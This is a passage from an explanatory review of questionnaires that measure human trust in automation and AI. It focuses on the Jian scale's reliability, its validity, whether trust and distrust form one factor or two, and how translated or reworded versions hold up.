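Researchers sometimes also give a questionnaire twice and check whether people's scores stay the same. The result is harder to interpret for trust, which ought to change with experience. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A retest between the first two drives would have made a properly working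 scale look unstable.

### Agreement with other measures and with behaviour

A scale can have clean factors and consistent items and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers check for this by comparing its scores with other measures. Convergent validity means that the scores correlate with other measures of the same or a similar concept. Divergent validity, often called discriminant validity, means that they correlate much less with measures of different concepts, such as workload.

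The Jian scale correlates strongly with Muir's, which suggests that the two measure the same thing. Razin and Feigh find the correlation surprising, because Muir's items are about what the machine can do, and Jian and colleagues had dropped most of the words that describe capability. They suspect that people read the scale's "reliable", "dependable" and "integrity" in ways its developers had not intended. Another possible explanation is that people who like a machine agree with any positive statement about it. A researcher could test this by also measuring how much people like the machine. If trust scores correlated as strongly with liking as with another trust scale, the case for a separate measure of trust would be weak.

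Scores on two questionnaires can also agree just because some people tick high numbers whatever the topic. To check for this, researchers can use a multitrait-multimethod design, in which they measure two concepts, such as trust and workload, each in two ways, such as by questionnaire and by interview. The two measures of trust should agree with each other better than the trust questionnaire agrees with the workload questionnaire.

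A scale has criterion validity if its scores match an outcome that matters. To test concurrent validity, researchers compare a new scale with an accepted standard at about the same time, but research on robots usually has no such standard, according to the HRI Scale Database glossary. To test predictive validity, they compare the scores with a later measurement, such as whether a pilot leaves the autopilot on during the next landing.

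Trust scales are hard to check against reliance because reliance also depends on workload, risk and self-confidence. If trust scores fail to predict reliance, the scale might be bad, or it might be measuring trust well in a situation where trust mattered little. Some studies measure intentions instead, which are easier to collect. Razin and Feigh pooled earlier studies and found a partial correlation of 0.63 between general trust and intention to use a system. But people usually report both in the same questionnaire, so some of the correlation may come from how they fill in questionnaires.

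An experiment can avoid part of the difficulty. If researchers make an autopilot fail more often for one group of pilots, that group should give it lower trust scores. Jian and colleagues proposed a test like this for their own scale. The test is fairly weak on its own, because a scale that measured only perceived performance would also pass it.

### Uneven steps between answers

Researchers nearly always average people's answers, which assumes that the steps between points on the scale are equal. Wei, Bolton and Humphrey (2020) asked whether trust ratings justify this assumption. On a seven-point scale, a person who moves from 3 to 4 has gone from mild doubt to the midpoint, while one who moves from 6 to 7 has gone from strong agreement to the strongest the scale allows. Both moves count as one point, but the changes in trust may not be the same size.

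The level of measurement determines how scores can be compared. On an ordinal scale, higher numbers mean more trust, but the distances between them are unknown. On an interval scale, the distances are equal, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a score of 6 means twice as much trust as a score of 3.

Unequal distances between the points on a rating scale can change a result. Suppose two pilots rate their trust in autopilot A at 4 and 4, and in autopilot B at 2 and 7. B has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the real distance from 2 to 4 is greater than the distance from 4 to 7, the pilots trust A more on average. We can't tell from the ratings which autopilot they trust more, because nobody has measured those distances.

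Many researchers average anyway, arguing that a total of 12 items has much finer steps than one item and that common statistical tests tolerate some unevenness. This is often reasonable when one machine's ratings are higher across the whole distribution, because its average will then be higher however the steps are spaced. It is riskier when the averages are close or the ratings are spread differently, as with A and B. Adding items does not help if people use the top of the scale the same way on all of them.

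Researchers can instead use statistics that need only the order of the answers, or item response theory, a family of models that can estimate from the data how much trust it takes to move people from one answer to the next. Even if the steps between answers were equal, researchers would not know which score fits an autopilot that works 90% of the time.

### How published scales fare

Few developers report all these checks. Razin and Feigh reviewed 62 questionnaires and looked at which checks their developers had published. They found at least some analysis of both consistency and validity for 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as a single factor and 54% of those with several factors. They found no analysis of either kind for 24% of the questionnaires, and nothing beyond alpha for another 24%.

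The gap between the two groups makes some sense, because a developer who says that trust has four parts will expect reviewers to ask for a factor analysis. But saying that trust has only one part is also a claim about factors, and the autopilot and seat example shows that it can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. The audit's standard was also generous, because it counted an analysis even if the results were poor.

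The HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, rates scales on 13 yes-or-no questions. At least two trained raters score each scale. On a sample of scales, the raters agreed on about 85% of the answers. Saad and colleagues say the raters disagreed most often about whether the items matched the definition.

The Jian scale met six of the 13 criteria, or 46%. The HRI Scale Database gives credit for explaining where the words came from, running an analysis to group them, explaining the number of factors, listing the initial words, describing how the researchers removed some, and listing the final items. It records seven failures:

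- Jian and colleagues gave no definition of trust.
- Without a definition, raters could not confirm that the items matched it.
- They had fewer than ten people per initial item. In the rating study, 120 students judged 96 words.
- They did not report loadings for all the items.
- They did not test the factor structure again, for instance with a confirmatory analysis.
- They reported no alpha, omega or similar figure.
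- They reported no test of validity.

Most of the later failures have one cause: Jian and colleagues had no answers to the 12 finished items from which to calculate anything.

A low rating here means that evidence is missing, not that the evidence is bad. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database deduct a point if a scale's developers did not do an analysis or did not report it, and they say that a scale without a perfect score may still be worth using. They also rate each paper separately, so later work doesn't raise the original's score. Razin and Feigh report that other researchers have since calculated alpha for the Jian scale and generally found values above 0.85. That fills one of the seven gaps, but the rating stays at 46%.

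The same rule produces some odd rankings. On the HRI Scale Database list, the first version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores 62%, while the second, which adds benevolence, scores 23%. Körber's scale also scores 62%, and Schaefer's scores 31%. The top trust scale, at 85%, is for industrial robots and includes the item "I knew the gripper would not drop the components", which would not apply to a pilot.

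The database covers 53 scales, most of them not about trust, and newer scales tend to have higher ratings (the correlation between rating and year of publication is 0.56). Saad and colleagues conclude that scales are getting better. Since the ratings depend on what papers report, some of the improvement may be due to better reporting.

Two older trust scales show why it matters whether evidence is missing or unfavorable. Researchers have rarely tested Muir's items for consistency or validity, so their quality is largely unknown. Dolgov and Kaltenbach retested Madsen and Gregor's scale in 2017. Razin and Feigh report that its alphas were above 0.8, overall and for each factor, but that the analysis found four factors instead of five and that these had low validity. More data might show that Muir's items are sound, but anyone who reports five separate scores from Madsen and Gregor's scale has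 to explain why two analyses failed to find those five factors.

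## Is distrust the opposite of trust, or something separate?

A single score on the Jian scale makes sense if distrust is simply low trust, but it mixes two different things if a person can both trust and distrust the same machine. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension and that distrust does not need a separate scale.

### Opposite words

Their evidence was the correlation between each word's average trust rating and its average distrust rating, across the 96 words students had rated. The correlation was -0.96 for trust in general and -0.95 for both trust between people and trust in machines.

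Each data point in these correlations is a word, so they show only that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, which few people would have doubted. Testing whether a pilot who trusts an autopilot more also distrusts it less would require data in which each point is a person rating a machine. "Happy" and "sad" would probably also correlate near -1 across a list of words, but a parent can feel both at a child's wedding.

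Jian and colleagues could not have checked this with their data, because different students rated trust and distrust. Averaging ratings over a group also removes most of the disagreement between its members, which tends to make correlations stronger than they are between individual ratings.

### People rating machines

In *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) gave the finished scale to 60 students after each of three trials of a monitoring task with an automated aid. According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, a US Army report by Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), Spain and colleagues compared three models: one factor, two unrelated factors, and two correlated factors. The third model fitted best, with the negative items on one factor and the positive items on the other. But the sample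 had only five people per item, half the usual minimum.

Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a short video of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car, and filled in the Jian scale after each, with "the AI" in place of "the system". One of the two machines performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for instance saying that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

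This gave 2,970 completed questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to compare one factor with two:

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Their cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (degrees of freedom) | 2857.47 (54) | 1256.79 (53) | Low, and not significant |
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | At most 0.08 |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | At least 0.95 |

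The two-factor model estimates the correlation between trust and distrust from the data, while the one-factor model in effect fixes it at -1. This is the only difference between the models, so their degrees of freedom differ by one. Estimating the correlation more than halved chi-squared, so the data are hard to reconcile with trust and distrust being perfect opposites.

The two-factor model's RMSEA was still well above the cut-off, and also above the looser limit of 0.08. Two factors describe the answers better than one but leave much unexplained. Near-duplicate items may be part of the reason. In the Army data, answers to "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" correlated at 0.90, far more closely than most other pairs of positive items.

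People's average scores for trust and distrust correlated at -0.70. Correcting for random error in the answers changes this only a little. The alphas were 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, so the corrected figure is

$$\frac{-0.70}{\sqrt{0.94\times0.88}}\approx-0.77$$

### What mixing good and bad machines does

The correlation of -0.70 comes from all the questionnaires together, about half of which were about machines that behaved badly. The average scores for each video were very different:

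| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, pedestrian at the crosswalk | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Some of the correlation therefore reflects differences between the machines rather than between people. We can separate the two using covariance, which is a correlation before dividing by the standard deviations. The total covariance is the average covariance among people who watched the same video plus the covariance between the averages in the table. The published figures give

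$$-2.12\approx-0.78+(-1.34)$$

The standard deviations within a video are about 1.26 for trust and 1.33 for distrust, so the average correlation among people who watched the same video is about

$$\frac{-0.78}{1.26\times1.33}\approx-0.46$$

When a machine behaves worse, trust falls and distrust rises by similar amounts. But among people who have seen the same machine behave the same way, those who trust it more distrust it only somewhat less. The second result is more relevant to comparing people who use the same machine, such as two pilots with the same autopilot.

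The correlation of -0.46 may exaggerate the separation between trust and distrust. Average trust in the bad machines was about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so many people must have scored at or near the bottom, where scores had little room to vary. Limited variation usually weakens a correlation.

The one-factor model fitted badly even though mixing the videos probably also improved its fit. Ratings on nearly all 12 items should differ between a good machine and a bad one, which makes the items look more like measures of a single dimension.

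### Do the other studies agree?

Wright and colleagues combined six studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. They analysed all 503 questionnaires from 91 people, then only each person's first questionnaire, in case people who had answered many times skewed the results. In both exploratory factor analyses, two factors had eigenvalues above 1 (7.20 and 1.98, then 8.13 and 1.47), and the third was below 0.6. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the two factors correlated at 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 in the first questionnaires alone.

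Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed 101 of 604 questionnaires for reasons including missing answers and suspiciously fast completion. They also removed any in which at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers, because they considered these contradictory. A person who answers 5 to both "I am wary of the system" and "I am confident in the system" may be careless or may feel both. The rule would exclude some people who feel both, so it probably made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were.

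Wright and colleagues then reanalysed one study to see whether separate scores reveal more than a combined one. In that study, 20 people each used four versions of an agent that explained itself to different degrees. The version that showed what it had learned from the participant had the highest trust score (5.16) and the lowest distrust score (2.14). The version whose reasoning participants had to complete themselves had the lowest trust score (4.50) and the highest distrust score (2.55). The gap between trust and distrust depended significantly on the version, and Wright and colleagues saw this as support for separating them. But a single dimension would produce the same result, because if distrust is the opposite of trust, one score has to rise when the other falls.

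They also found that people's estimates of the agent's errors correlated significantly with trust for all four versions, but with distrust for only one. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the small sample alone may explain why the other three correlations with distrust were not significant.

*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed four flight-simulator experiments with 129 students. The multilevel analysis separated differences between people from changes in the same person across trials, which matters because one person's repeated answers are not independent. Trust and distrust again formed distinct factors.

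The students had also completed a scale that Chancey and colleagues adapted from Madsen and Gregor's, with items on performance, process and purpose. The two scales were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust factor weakly or moderately predicted all three parts of the other scale, while its distrust factor predicted none of them. Reversing the distrust items and adding them to the trust score may therefore move that score further from what Lee and See meant by trust.

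In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, each with 270 people, who read short descriptions of AI systems instead of watching or using them. The systems included a self-driving car and an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The first study varied how well the system performed, and the second varied its integrity, for instance whether the assistant secretly favoured companies that had paid for a higher place on the list.

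Their exploratory analysis of the first study found two factors, although "I am wary of the system" loaded on both. In the second study they tested two versions of the two-factor model, one with that item on the trust factor and one with it on the distrust factor. The version with it on the distrust factor fitted better, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. They didn't compare either version with a one-factor model, so the results don't show whether two factors are better than one.

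| Study | Who answered, and about what | Factor solution |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and colleagues | 60 students, an aid for monitoring | Two correlated factors fitted better than one, or than two unrelated factors |
| Wright and colleagues | 91 people, agents that help find targets | Two correlated factors |
| Yamani and colleagues | 129 students, a warning system in a flight simulator | Two distinct factors |
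| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 people, videos of a chatbot and a car | Two correlated factors fitted better than one |
| McGrath and colleagues | 540 people, written descriptions of AI systems | Two correlated factors, with no one-factor model for comparison |

The studies agree on the number of factors but disagree about whether to use a single score. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against it, while McGrath and colleagues do so and judge the scale a valid measure of trust in AI. In their data, scores were much higher for good systems than for bad ones and predicted whether people said they would use a system. People who generally trust machines also tended to score higher, though this was less consistent when the system performed badly.

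McGrath and colleagues justify the single score by the high internal consistency of all 12 items (alpha = 0.94). This is weak support, because alpha can be high even when a scale contains two unrelated groups of items. Their better argument is that a general trust factor may lie behind both trust and distrust. Factor analysis of this scale can't test that, because with only two factors, a model in which a general factor causes both fits exactly as well as one in which they are merely correlated.

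### Is the second factor only a matter of wording?

All five distrust items are unfavourable to the machine, and all seven trust items are favourable or neutral. Some people misread unfavourable items or overlook that a high rating on them is negative. Others agree with whatever they read. Either habit makes answers to the unfavourable items more similar to one another than to the rest, and factor analysis can then find a "distrust" factor that reflects how people fill in questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with questionnaires on usability and website appearance, and McGrath and colleagues also say they cannot rule it out.

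The agreement between the five studies does not answer this objection, because they all used the same 12 items and an artefact of the wording would appear in all of them. Biermann, Otten and Ziefle, in *Understanding Trust in Automation*, started from what people associate with trust and distrust in transport and medicine, and their factor analyses also separated the two. But any questionnaire in which every distrust item is unfavourable has the same problem.

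Scharowski and colleagues reply that the case of trust differs from that of websites because theory gives reasons to expect two dimensions. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that trust and distrust are two ways of coping with uncertainty. In his account, a person who trusts sets aside the bad outcomes and takes the risk, while a person who distrusts concentrates on them and takes precautions. Roy Lewicki and colleagues, who study trust in organisations, added that trust rests on feelings such as hope and confidence, while distrust rests on fear and cynicism, and that the absence of hope is not the same as fear.

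On this view, a person can be high or low on each:

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Has seen a chatbot write excellent poems and relies on it for everything | Uses the chatbot for poems but checks every scientific reference it gives |
| **Low trust** | Has never used a chatbot and has no opinion of it | Has been given false references and avoids the chatbot |

The example of the person who is high on both trust and distrust is weaker evidence for two dimensions than it seems. Someone who trusts the chatbot with poems but distrusts it with references could be high on a single dimension for one task and low on it for the other. Asking "to do what?", as Mayer and colleagues do, removes the apparent conflict. The newcomer is harder to place on one dimension, because having no opinion of a chatbot differs from thinking it moderately trustworthy. However, a researcher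 could also capture that difference by asking how sure people are of their answers.

The argument from emotion isn't decisive either, because gaining and losing money lie on one dimension and still arouse different feelings. However, Scharowski and colleagues found that positive feelings after a video correlated at 0.41 with trust but only -0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at -0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations for each kind of feeling should differ only in sign.

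But a tendency to tick high numbers could also produce this pattern, because it makes all four correlations more positive. If the true correlations with positive feelings were 0.29 and -0.29, adding 0.12 to each would give the reported 0.41 and -0.17. Adding 0.07 to -0.39 and 0.39 gives the other reported pair, -0.32 and 0.46. The emotion ratings therefore can't rule out this explanation, though the arithmetic doesn't show that people answered this way.

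Researchers have a good theoretical reason to look for distrust as something separate from trust, but theory can't show that these five items measure it. Several of the five are also about deception or harm, while many of the seven positive items are about whether the system works. A pilot may think an autopilot is unreliable without thinking it is deceptive, so this difference in subject alone could produce two factors.

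### A study that could decide it

To separate meaning from wording, researchers would have to write favourable and unfavourable items about both trust and distrust:

| | Favourable to the machine | Unfavourable to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **About trust** | I am confident in the autopilot | I lack confidence in the autopilot |
| **About distrust** | I have no suspicions about the autopilot | I am suspicious of the autopilot |

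Pilots would rate one autopilot on one task, with several items of each type in random order. If distrust is a separate attitude, the suspicion items should form one factor and the confidence items another, regardless of wording. If the second factor comes from wording, the favourable items should form one factor and the unfavourable items the other. If neither grouping fits better than a single factor, trust and distrust are opposites. Both effects could also be present, and a confirmatory analysis can estimate the size of each.

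Researchers could also test whether distrust is separate from trust by observing behaviour. Luhmann's theory implies that distrust leads people to protect themselves, so among pilots with equal trust scores, the more distrustful should check their instruments more often. Scharowski and colleagues suggest a related study of whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If distrust scores don't improve predictions of what people do, there is little practical reason to collect them separately.

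### Why the scoring matters

If $T$ is a person's average on the seven trust items and $D$ their average on the five distrust items, the combined score is

$$\frac{7T+5(8-D)}{12}$$

Suppose one pilot averages 1 on both sets of items, and another averages 5 on the trust items and 6.6 on the distrust items. Their scores are

$$\frac{7\times1+5\times7}{12}=3.5\qquad\frac{7\times5+5\times1.4}{12}=3.5$$

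The pilot who averages 1 on both may know nothing about the autopilot and so have no reason to trust or suspect it. The other pilot may have seen it fly well for months and then learned that its maker had concealed a fault. Information about the autopilot's record might help the first pilot, but the second needs someone to fix the fault. A researcher with only the combined score could not tell the two pilots apart.

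The newcomer's answers also look the same as those of someone who ticked 1 for every item to finish quickly. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires with 12 identical answers to guard against such carelessness. This is sensible, but it could also remove people who really have no opinion.

The choice of scoring makes much less difference when comparing a good machine with a bad one. Using the averages from Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the combined score is about 5.0 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.5 for the one that answered wrongly, and the separate scores lead to the same conclusion. Reporting the trust and distrust averages separately is still safer, because readers can calculate the combined score from them but not the reverse.

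McGrath and colleagues' short form of the scale leaves out the distrust items. They wanted a questionnaire short enough to answer repeatedly during a task, so they looked for the items that agreed best with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. They chose "I can trust the AI assistant", "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable".

Two further studies of about 180 people each tested the short form. Half the people in each study got the full scale and half got the short one. In the study that varied performance, average scores on the full scale were 3.45 for the bad assistant and 5.05 for the good one. On the short form they were 2.66 and 5.22, a larger gap. The short form also predicted people's intention to follow the assistant's advice about as well as the full scale did (standardised coefficients of 0.75 and 0.83). The short form's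 alpha was 0.97, high enough to suggest that its three items largely repeat one another.

The short form avoids the problem of unfavourable wording. It would also distinguish the two pilots, since the newcomer would score about 1 and the experienced pilot probably about 5. But a score of 5 would make the experienced pilot look like a satisfied user and would hide the suspicion that the full scale recorded.

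## Does a scale still work when its wording, language or subject changes?

The short form replaces "the system" in Jian and colleagues' items with "the AI assistant". Such changes are routine. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications use modified versions of existing questionnaires, and add that researchers rarely retest a questionnaire after changing it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated scale can easily undermine it.

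Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that even the original Jian scale skews people's answers toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so the bias could affect many published scores. If the bias adds about the same amount to every score, researchers can still compare two autopilots, because the extra points cancel out. But they can't conclude that pilots trust an autopilot just because its average trust score is above the midpoint.

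### How small changes alter answers

Some researchers reverse the wording of items so that people who agree with everything don't get high scores. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, "The system is efficient in that it works very quickly" became "The system is inefficient in that it works very slowly".

These two statements are not exact opposites, because a system can work at a moderate speed. Someone who thinks the system does might answer 2 out of 7 to both. Reversing the second answer turns it into a 6, so the same opinion counts as 2 in one version of the questionnaire and 6 in the other.

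The labels on the answers can also change the scores. The Jian scale runs from "not at all" to "extremely", while many other questionnaires run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A pilot who knows nothing about an autopilot may be "not at all" confident in it and "not at all" suspicious of it, and so answer 1 to both items. With agreement labels, the same pilot would probably choose the midpoint, 4, for both.

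Studies of whether it matters which end of the scale comes first have also had mixed results. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found little or no effect when 1,198 university students took a personality test. But people know their own personalities well, and the order may affect their answers more when they rate a machine they have only just encountered.

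Sometimes a scale's original wording is unclear in a new study. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a human hand, a humanlike robot hand or a three-fingered gripper pointing at boxes. They planned to use a trust questionnaire about "the system", but in a pilot test some people who saw the human hand thought this meant the stage set. They changed the word to "arm", although they knew of earlier advice against altering the items. The change was probably right, because with the original wording people would have rated different things.

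Other changes replace the thing people are rating. *Motivation to interaction media*, a study of self-driving vehicles, adapted the Jian scale to ask about the car's "interaction mode/virtual image", with items such as "The interaction mode/virtual image is deceptive". A passenger could find the virtual image honest and still not trust the car to brake. The researchers describe the original scale as validated, but that is little evidence that a version with a different subject is valid.

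### When equal scores mean equal trust

A scale has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of trust can be expected to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. The groups may be people in two countries, or people rating two machines. To test for it, researchers extend the factor model so that each group has its own values:

$$x_{ig}=\tau_{ig}+\lambda_{ig}F+e_{ig}$$

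The subscript $g$ marks the group, and the loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is now the number of points an answer rises for each unit of trust. The new term, the intercept $\tau_{ig}$, is the expected answer from someone whose trust is at the zero point of $F$. Researchers can set that zero point at one group's average trust.

They then fit the model to both groups at once and add restrictions in order:

| Step | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
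|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to other things, and how much it changes |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, the groups differ in that respect. Researchers commonly accept a restriction if it lowers the comparative fit index (CFI) by no more than 0.01. When only one or two items fail, they can let those items differ between the groups and compare trust using the rest.

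Suppose pilots in two countries each lose two units of trust after an autopilot fails. If the loadings are 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, average scores fall by two points in the first and one point in the second. A researcher who assumed equal loadings would conclude that the second country's pilots were more forgiving.

Unequal intercepts distort comparisons of averages. One Jian item is about whether the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. A car can injure people in ways that a chatbot answering simple questions cannot, so someone who distrusts both equally may still rate the car higher on this item. A two-point difference would raise the average of the five distrust items by 0.4. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the car that drove safely scored 0.59 higher on distrust than the chatbot that answered correctly. A two-point difference on this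 item alone would account for about two thirds of that gap.

McGrath and colleagues provide some evidence that the Jian scale works for different kinds of AI. They measured the gap between good and bad versions of each system in standard deviations:

| System | Good against bad performance | High against low integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Assistant for choosing a phone plan | 1.9 | 2.5 |
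| Medical diagnosis app | 1.9 | not included |
| Flight-booking app | not included | 1.5 |

These gaps are large, so the scale can separate a good system from a bad one in each case. They don't establish invariance, because each gap was measured within a single system. Low integrity also lowered scores more for the phone-plan assistant than for the flight-booking app. People may have minded the assistant's behaviour more, or the items may suit an adviser better than a booking service, and the size of the gaps doesn't show which.

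Merwin and colleagues faced an even harder comparison, because they measured trust in a human hand as well as in two machines. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.92 for the humanlike robot hand, 3.48 for the human hand and 3.40 for the gripper. People may have trusted the robot hand more than the human one, but they may also have interpreted questions about reliability differently when the arm was obviously a person's. Only 35 or 36 people saw each hand, too few for a convincing test of invariance.

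The tests can miss differences in how people use the rating scale. If people in one country rate every trust item half a point higher whatever they think of the machine, the loadings and intercepts can look equal, and the extra half point will appear in the model as greater trust. The distrust items may help reveal the problem, since people who choose high numbers everywhere will also seem more distrustful.

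### The Jian scale in Chinese

*Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* describes a careful translation. Two psychologists translated the items separately and agreed on one version, which a bilingual psychologist translated back into English. The researchers then compared this with the original and asked ten people to point out anything unclear. These checks catch wrong words, but they can't show whether the Chinese word for "wary" is as strong as the English one.

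The researchers gave the Chinese version to 310 people for an exploratory analysis and to another 508 for a confirmatory one. Two factors emerged, with seven items on one and five on the other, as in the English studies since Spain and colleagues. The alphas for the whole scale were 0.89 and 0.85. The researchers say this replicates the original structure, although Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust were a single dimension. Like Jian and colleagues, they average all 12 items into a single trust score.

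So the items seem to group the same way after translation, which is roughly what configural invariance requires. The study had no English-speaking group, so it could not test whether the loadings and intercepts also stayed the same. The researchers hope their version will help with comparisons between cultures, and they mention earlier reports that trust in automation differs across cultures. Until someone tests both language versions together, a lower average in one country could reflect either less trust or a more strongly worded translation.

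The subject changed along with the language. The study was an online survey that gave people no machine to try, and the researchers present the scale as a measure of the general tendency to trust automation. It may measure that well, but the results don't show how it would work for pilots rating an autopilot they have just flown with.

To check validity, the researchers compared scores on the scale with scores on a questionnaire about trust in other people and found a correlation of 0.22. They count this as support, but it is weak, because the two scores share only about 5% of their variation. In their first study, McGrath and colleagues found no significant correlation between trust in people and trust in any of three AI systems. The two results are compatible, because about 90 people rated each system, and in a group that size a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant.

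Researchers can also write a new scale in the local language. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), nine assessors in China judged whether each item fitted Lee and See's model of trust. After the first round, the developers removed an item on dependability and added one on integrity, and 21 items remained after the second. Chinese speakers may find items written in Chinese more natural than translated ones. But the scores are harder to compare with those from an English scale, because the comparison requires at least some shared items.

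### Scales for generative AI

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* applies older ideas about trust to chatbots. The researchers started with 14 items on competence, benevolence, integrity, emotional responsiveness, and transparency. After a pilot survey of 127 people and interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school, they surveyed 934 adults, using 455 of the responses to find the factors and the other 479 to test them.

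The competence items stayed together, but the benevolence and integrity items did not form separate factors. Both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with competence, and the researchers dropped all four. The ten remaining items formed three factors, which the researchers call instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. The three-factor model fitted much better than a single-factor model (CFI of 0.967 against 0.767, and RMSEA of 0.071 against 0.179).

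Dropping the integrity items left the scale with no item on whether the AI is truthful. The instrumental items cover stable performance, meeting the user's needs and powerful capabilities, but none directly covers whether the answers are correct. This is a serious gap in a scale for systems that can write fluent false statements.

A different problem with the transparency items is that they measure what would raise people's trust, not how much they trust the AI now. All three begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could" and then mention explaining how they work, explaining their outputs or providing sources. The researchers wrote them this way because interviewees often said that their confidence depended on being able to check an answer. The items' nearly identical wording may also partly explain why they form a factor.

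The overall score is the average of the three parts, each rated from 1 to 5. Someone who scores 2 on instrumental trust, 2 on relational trust and 5 on transparency therefore gets the same overall score, 3, as someone who scores 4, 3 and 2. The first person has little trust in AI and badly wants to see its sources, while the second is fairly happy with it. In the survey, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes, after the researchers controlled for the other two parts. This suggests that a high transparency score does not indicate a high level of trust.

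Developers of other scales for generative AI disagree about what belongs in them. The Chinese study lists a 2026 questionnaire by Rafikova and Voronin with eight parts. Five closely match the five in Madsen and Gregor's scale for computer advice, and the others are helpfulness, autonomy and institutional credibility. A 2026 scale by Balázs includes "suspension of critical judgment" in trust. A user who insists on checking every source would probably score low on that part and high on the Chinese scale's transparency items, so two scales meant to measure trust in generative AI could give opposite results for the same person.

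### One score for a machine with many uses

An autopilot has a narrow job, so two pilots who rate "the system" are thinking about much the same thing. Two people who rate a chatbot may have quite different tasks in mind, such as drafting letters, summarising the news or answering medical questions.

The interviews in the Chinese study show that trust can depend on the task. One person had few worries about accuracy in AI-written fiction but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. The final questionnaire nevertheless refers to "generative AI tools" in general, which covers many tasks and products.

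Suppose two people both trust a chatbot at 6 out of 7 for drafting letters and at 2 for legal references. One uses it for letters 80% of the time and the other for references 80% of the time. If each answers a general question by averaging over their own use, they give

$$0.8\times6+0.2\times2=5.2\qquad0.2\times6+0.8\times2=2.8$$

Two people can agree completely about what a chatbot does well, yet one may look trusting and the other distrustful on a general measure of trust in AI. A general score may still help predict whether people will try a new AI product. But it can't show whether either person trusts the chatbot too much, because there is no single level of performance to compare the score with.

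Researchers can avoid this by naming the task, such as by asking whether people can rely on the chatbot for legal references. The new wording would also need testing, but everyone would be rating the same thing. Researchers can also let people skip questions that don't apply, as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust does, according to Kohn and colleagues. But two people's averages may then come from different questions.

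### Watching a machine and using one

Much of the evidence for using the Jian scale with AI comes from people who watched videos or read short descriptions of the AI but never used it. McGrath and colleagues checked in a pilot study that people saw some risk in the situations described, but the risk was to an imagined user.

Wright and colleagues found the same two factors among people who had just worked with an agent, so the broad structure seems to hold whether people watch an agent or use one.

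The item "I am familiar with the system" fitted poorly in Wright and colleagues' data. The two factors accounted for 48% of the variation in answers to it, compared with 52% to 89% for the other eleven items. They say it should probably be considered for removal, though they kept it because they were examining the existing scale. The item is a particular problem when comparing viewers with users, because an hour with a bad autopilot makes a pilot more familiar with it but gives no reason to trust it.

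Viewers may also interpret questions about harm differently, because nothing the machine does can hurt them. Merwin and colleagues left out a set of questions about how safe people felt because participants never interacted with the hands directly. But they kept a trust questionnaire item about harmful or injurious outcomes, and much the same objection applies to it.

A direct test would have some people work with a chatbot while others watch recordings of those sessions. Both groups would see the same successes and mistakes, so researchers could test whether the items have the same loadings and intercepts in each group. If they do, a difference in average scores would be better evidence that using a machine changes how much people trust it. Otherwise, researchers should not use viewers' scores to predict how much users will trust the same machine.

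## Do questions about honesty and integrity make sense when asked about a machine?

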